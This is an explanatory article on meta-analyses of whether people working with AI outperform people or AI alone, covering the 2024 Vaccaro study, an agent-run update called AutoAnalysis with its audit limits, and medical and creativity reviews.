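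Pooling can't correct for studies that nobody published. If disappointing results go unpublished, a problem called publication bias, the average will be too favourable. To look for this, researchers plot each result against its standard error. The points should form a funnel, with precise studies near the average and imprecise ones scattered evenly on both sides. Egger's test checks whether imprecise studies report systematically different effects. Trim-and-fill adds hypothetical studies until the funnel is symmetrical, then recalculates the average. A lopsided funnel can have other causes. For example, small studies may find different effects because they give each participant more training.

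### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers for experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers that qualified contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, mostly from AI that classified or predicted things rather than generating text.

| People with AI compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
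|---|---|---|
| People alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, people with AI did much better than the weaker party alone and slightly worse than the stronger one. But the synergy results varied widely, with an I² of 97.7% and a τ² of 1.19. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −2.4 and 1.9, and roughly four in ten are positive. In a direct count, 140 of 315 accuracy results on decision tasks (44%) showed synergy.

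Two features of the experiments went with large differences in synergy.

| | Effect sizes | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

In decision tasks, people chose between options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text. The 0.19 figure for creation tasks could be due to chance, since its confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

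An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong illustrates the effect of whether people or the AI are better at a task alone. It used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's 73%. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

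Part of the pattern would appear even if people ignored the AI completely. Synergy would then be zero where people were stronger and negative where the AI was stronger. But ignoring the AI cannot produce the positive synergy of 0.46, so people in those experiments must have used some of its advice well.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to synergy. Dividing the work in advance looked more promising, but only three experiments tested it. In one, an AI model classified the images it was likely to get right and passed the rest to a person. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

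The funnel plot for synergy was roughly symmetrical. For augmentation, less precise studies reported larger effects, so the pooled estimate of 0.64 may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues did not adjust it because the available corrections can correct too much.

### What the referees challenged

Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* shows that the paper changed a great deal before publication. The first version was *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, the study of ratios in 25 papers from 2021. It also included experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3.

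One referee objected to relying on a single year of papers and a single task. Another thought the pooled results were more durable than the ratio, and wanted to know which features of a study were associated with synergy. The researchers dropped the ratio and the GPT-3 experiments, extended the search to 2023, and added the comparisons by task and by whether people or the AI were stronger. In the next round of review, a referee disliked the name "weak synergy" for an improvement over people alone, because the AI does not benefit from it, and suggested "augmentation". Another asked for separate results according to who was stronger, which the researchers added in a supplement.

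In their revision, the researchers did less to answer a third referee from the first round, who pointed out that hospitals and courts keep people involved largely to catch rare, serious errors. Average accuracy hardly reflects such errors. They recommended scores that weight errors by the harm they do, and said augmentation was a suitable measure where full automation was not an option. But reanalysing old experiments cannot supply the missing evidence on rare errors. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases, a test with 100 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none.

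The researchers had registered in advance most of the features they compared, including the type of task. They had not registered whether the human or the AI performed better alone, but the effect of this feature was so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

### A review carried out by AI agents

Published research grows too fast for occasional reviews by hand. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in that field alone, published in less than four years. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone therefore had AI agents take over their own review and repeat it regularly to include new papers. The results here are from 26 October 2026.

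1. **Search.** In June 2026, the researchers collected 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. For every paper that passes the full review, an agent then looks up the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. This produced 15,495 records. GPT-6.1 Sol checks each paper's details and whether it is peer-reviewed.
2. **Screening.** The same model reads titles and abstracts. It kept 2,403 papers.
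3. **Full-text review.** GPT-6 Astra finds a copy of each paper and checks it against all the criteria. It kept 420.
4. **Extraction.** GPT-6 Astra records the averages, standard deviations, group sizes and features of each experiment. This gave 1,955 effect sizes.
5. **Audit.** Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, rechecks a sample of the decisions at each stage.

To qualify, a paper had to be in English and report a peer-reviewed experiment that measured people's performance with and without generative AI. It did not need to test the AI alone, which was a requirement in 2024.

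| | 2024 analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, and both found that AI helps people but that human-AI pairs perform worse than the better of the two alone. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in AutoAnalysis tested the AI alone, so the newer synergy estimate rests on about half as many experiments as the older one. It also weakens to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so its sign is more trustworthy than its size. As in the 2024 analysis, smaller experiments reported more augmentation, though trim-and-fill, a check for publication bias, added no missing studies.

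Augmentation was larger when the AI alone outperformed people alone than when people outperformed the AI. It was also larger when people and AI did separate parts of the task and when the AI explained its output. It was smaller for crowdworkers. Vaccaro and colleagues report that only dividing the task was linked to more synergy. The 2024 analysis had found no significant difference for explanations or crowdworkers, which is a reason not to build a product around either finding yet.

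### How far the audits go

Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, review and extraction). They call this a sanity check because they were judging their own system. The auditing agent, which drew separate samples of 30, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the review decisions, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or group sizes. The review decisions it disagreed with were on papers whose full text it could not open.

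These percentages are less reassuring than they look because most papers fail at each stage. An auditor that rejected every paper without reading it would also agree with about 84% of the screening decisions and 83% of the review decisions. Kappa would have corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

Even perfect agreement would not prove that the decisions were right, because two models trained on much the same text may misread an unusual experiment in the same way. To measure accuracy, researchers need correct answers from people who did not build the system. *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles* comes closer to this. It reports a score of 0.96 out of 1, which reflects both how many of the relevant articles the method found and how many of its choices were relevant. However, people checked some of the model's decisions, so the score does not show how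 well agents work alone.

The samples are also small. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%, or some 40 of the 420 papers. Wrong rejections could matter more, because the screening agent rejected about 13,000 records. If 1% of those were eligible, the analysis is missing about 130 papers. The close match with the 2024 results, which people extracted by hand, makes a large failure less likely but doesn't rule out errors of this size.

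### Medicine and creative work

Pooling studies from a single field avoids some of the problems of averaging across fields as different as radiology and story writing. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combines 23 studies of clinicians reading scans. In its pooled estimates, clinicians found 79% of cancers with AI, compared with 66% alone, and correctly cleared 87% of people without cancer, compared with 82% alone. The review describes the overall improvement as not statistically significant, so the evidence of augmentation is weaker than it appears from the percentages.

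Those figures don't include AI alone. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports that, on average, AI alone found 89% of fractures, unaided readers 83% and readers with AI 88%, with similar rates of false alarms. This looks like augmentation without synergy, but only three studies covered readers with AI, and the three averages come from different sets of studies, whose scans may have differed in difficulty. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on the HIFA health-information forum, summarizes 52 clinical studies and reaches the same broad conclusion. It also reports that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

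*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people and AI were much more evenly matched in creative work.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone, compared with people alone | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 | 100 |
| Creativity of people with AI, compared with people alone | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 21 |
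| Diversity of ideas with AI, compared with people alone | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 | 6 |

AI made people's ideas slightly more creative but much more alike. That might suit a novelist but not a publisher looking for variety among a hundred manuscripts. An analysis that pooled only the quality of each idea would not have detected the increase in similarity.

The near tie between AI and people is the least secure of these findings. One paper supplied 52 of the 100 results, and the model treated them as independent. Holzner and colleagues checked that no single result determined the average, but removing one result at a time still leaves at least 51 from that paper. The funnel plot was also lopsided. Trim-and-fill added 24 hypothetical studies to correct for this, which moved the average from −0.05 to 0.36, in favour of AI. The funnel plot for people with AI was not lopsided, but that estimate's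 interval includes zero when any one of certain results is left out.

The review also does not compare people using AI with AI alone, so it measures augmentation, not synergy. It is not fully independent of AutoAnalysis, which used studies from the review for the initial search.

### Does combining people and AI usually hurt?

Both large analyses found that people working with AI did clearly better than people working alone. Compared with AI alone, the 2024 average was slightly positive. Tasks at which the AI was very poor raised that average a lot, but in a simple count of the accuracy results on decision tasks, people with AI still beat the AI alone in 52% of cases. The combination loses on average only to someone who already knows whether people or AI are better at the task and always picks the better one. The synergy average of −0.35 is based on that comparison, so it doesn't show that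 combining people and AI usually makes things worse.

The evidence for that loss comes from a minority of experiments. In AutoAnalysis, 88% of the experiments had no AI-alone arm. Such arms are more common in medical diagnosis. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 36 of 67 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI also reported the AI's own score. Researchers can run this arm only where the AI can do the whole task, and they may tend to run it where they expect the AI to do well. The negative average may not apply, then, to tasks that an AI cannot finish alone. This limitation doesn't affect the estimate of augmentation, which doesn't depend on the AI-alone arm.

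The synergy calculation is also biased downward, because researchers choose the better baseline, human or AI, after seeing the scores. Suppose people and an AI are equally good, and each average comes from 50 scores with a standard deviation of 20. Each average then has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the higher of the two will be, on average, 1.6 points above the true level. A human-AI pair that is as good as either one alone would therefore appear to have a synergy of about −1.6 points, or a g of −0.08.

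The bias almost disappears if the true gap between people and AI is 10 points. It could produce the −0.23 by itself only if each arm had about six scores and people and AI truly performed equally well in every experiment. This calculation leaves out the noise from using few test cases, and some experiments used as few as 15 images. The bias therefore probably makes the average look somewhat worse than it is, but is unlikely to explain the full −0.23.

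Because the bias works against finding synergy, a positive result is more convincing. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports such a result. People managed stock with advice from a language model, which in turn had advice from a conventional ordering algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of two alternatives: people using the algorithm without the language model, and the language model using the algorithm without people.

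The sizes of the pooled effects may also well be out of date. Peer review takes months or years, and AutoAnalysis excludes preprints, so its experiments lag behind the models people now use. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested a newer model, GPT-5, though it too is no longer a leading one. Clinicians considering difficult kidney cases included the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time alone and 57.5% of the time with AI. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time. Augmentation was therefore about 20 percentage points and synergy about −20. One trial cannot represent all newer models, but it suggests that better AI can increase augmentation and still leave synergy strongly negative. The basic pattern in the pooled results has thus lasted through at least one change of technology.

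The features linked to better results are a weaker guide, because nobody randomly assigned them. Holzner and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 improved people's creativity by 0.59 and GPT-4 by only 0.09. The studies of GPT-3.5 probably used different tasks or participants, since switching to the older model is unlikely to make people more creative. The advantage of creation tasks in the 2024 analysis could have a similar explanation. People with AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 in creation tasks, compared with 0.22 in decision tasks, so the AI of the time may have been bad at writing and drawing. That would have made people the stronger party, which was itself associated with more synergy.

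*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that many of the experiments in the same 2024 data gave people little chance to learn when the AI was right, for example by never telling them whether their answers were correct. If so, the design of the experiments partly explains the negative average. But this explanation also rests on comparing studies that differ in other ways. To test it, researchers could give people the same task and the same AI, and tell a random half of them the correct answer after each decision.
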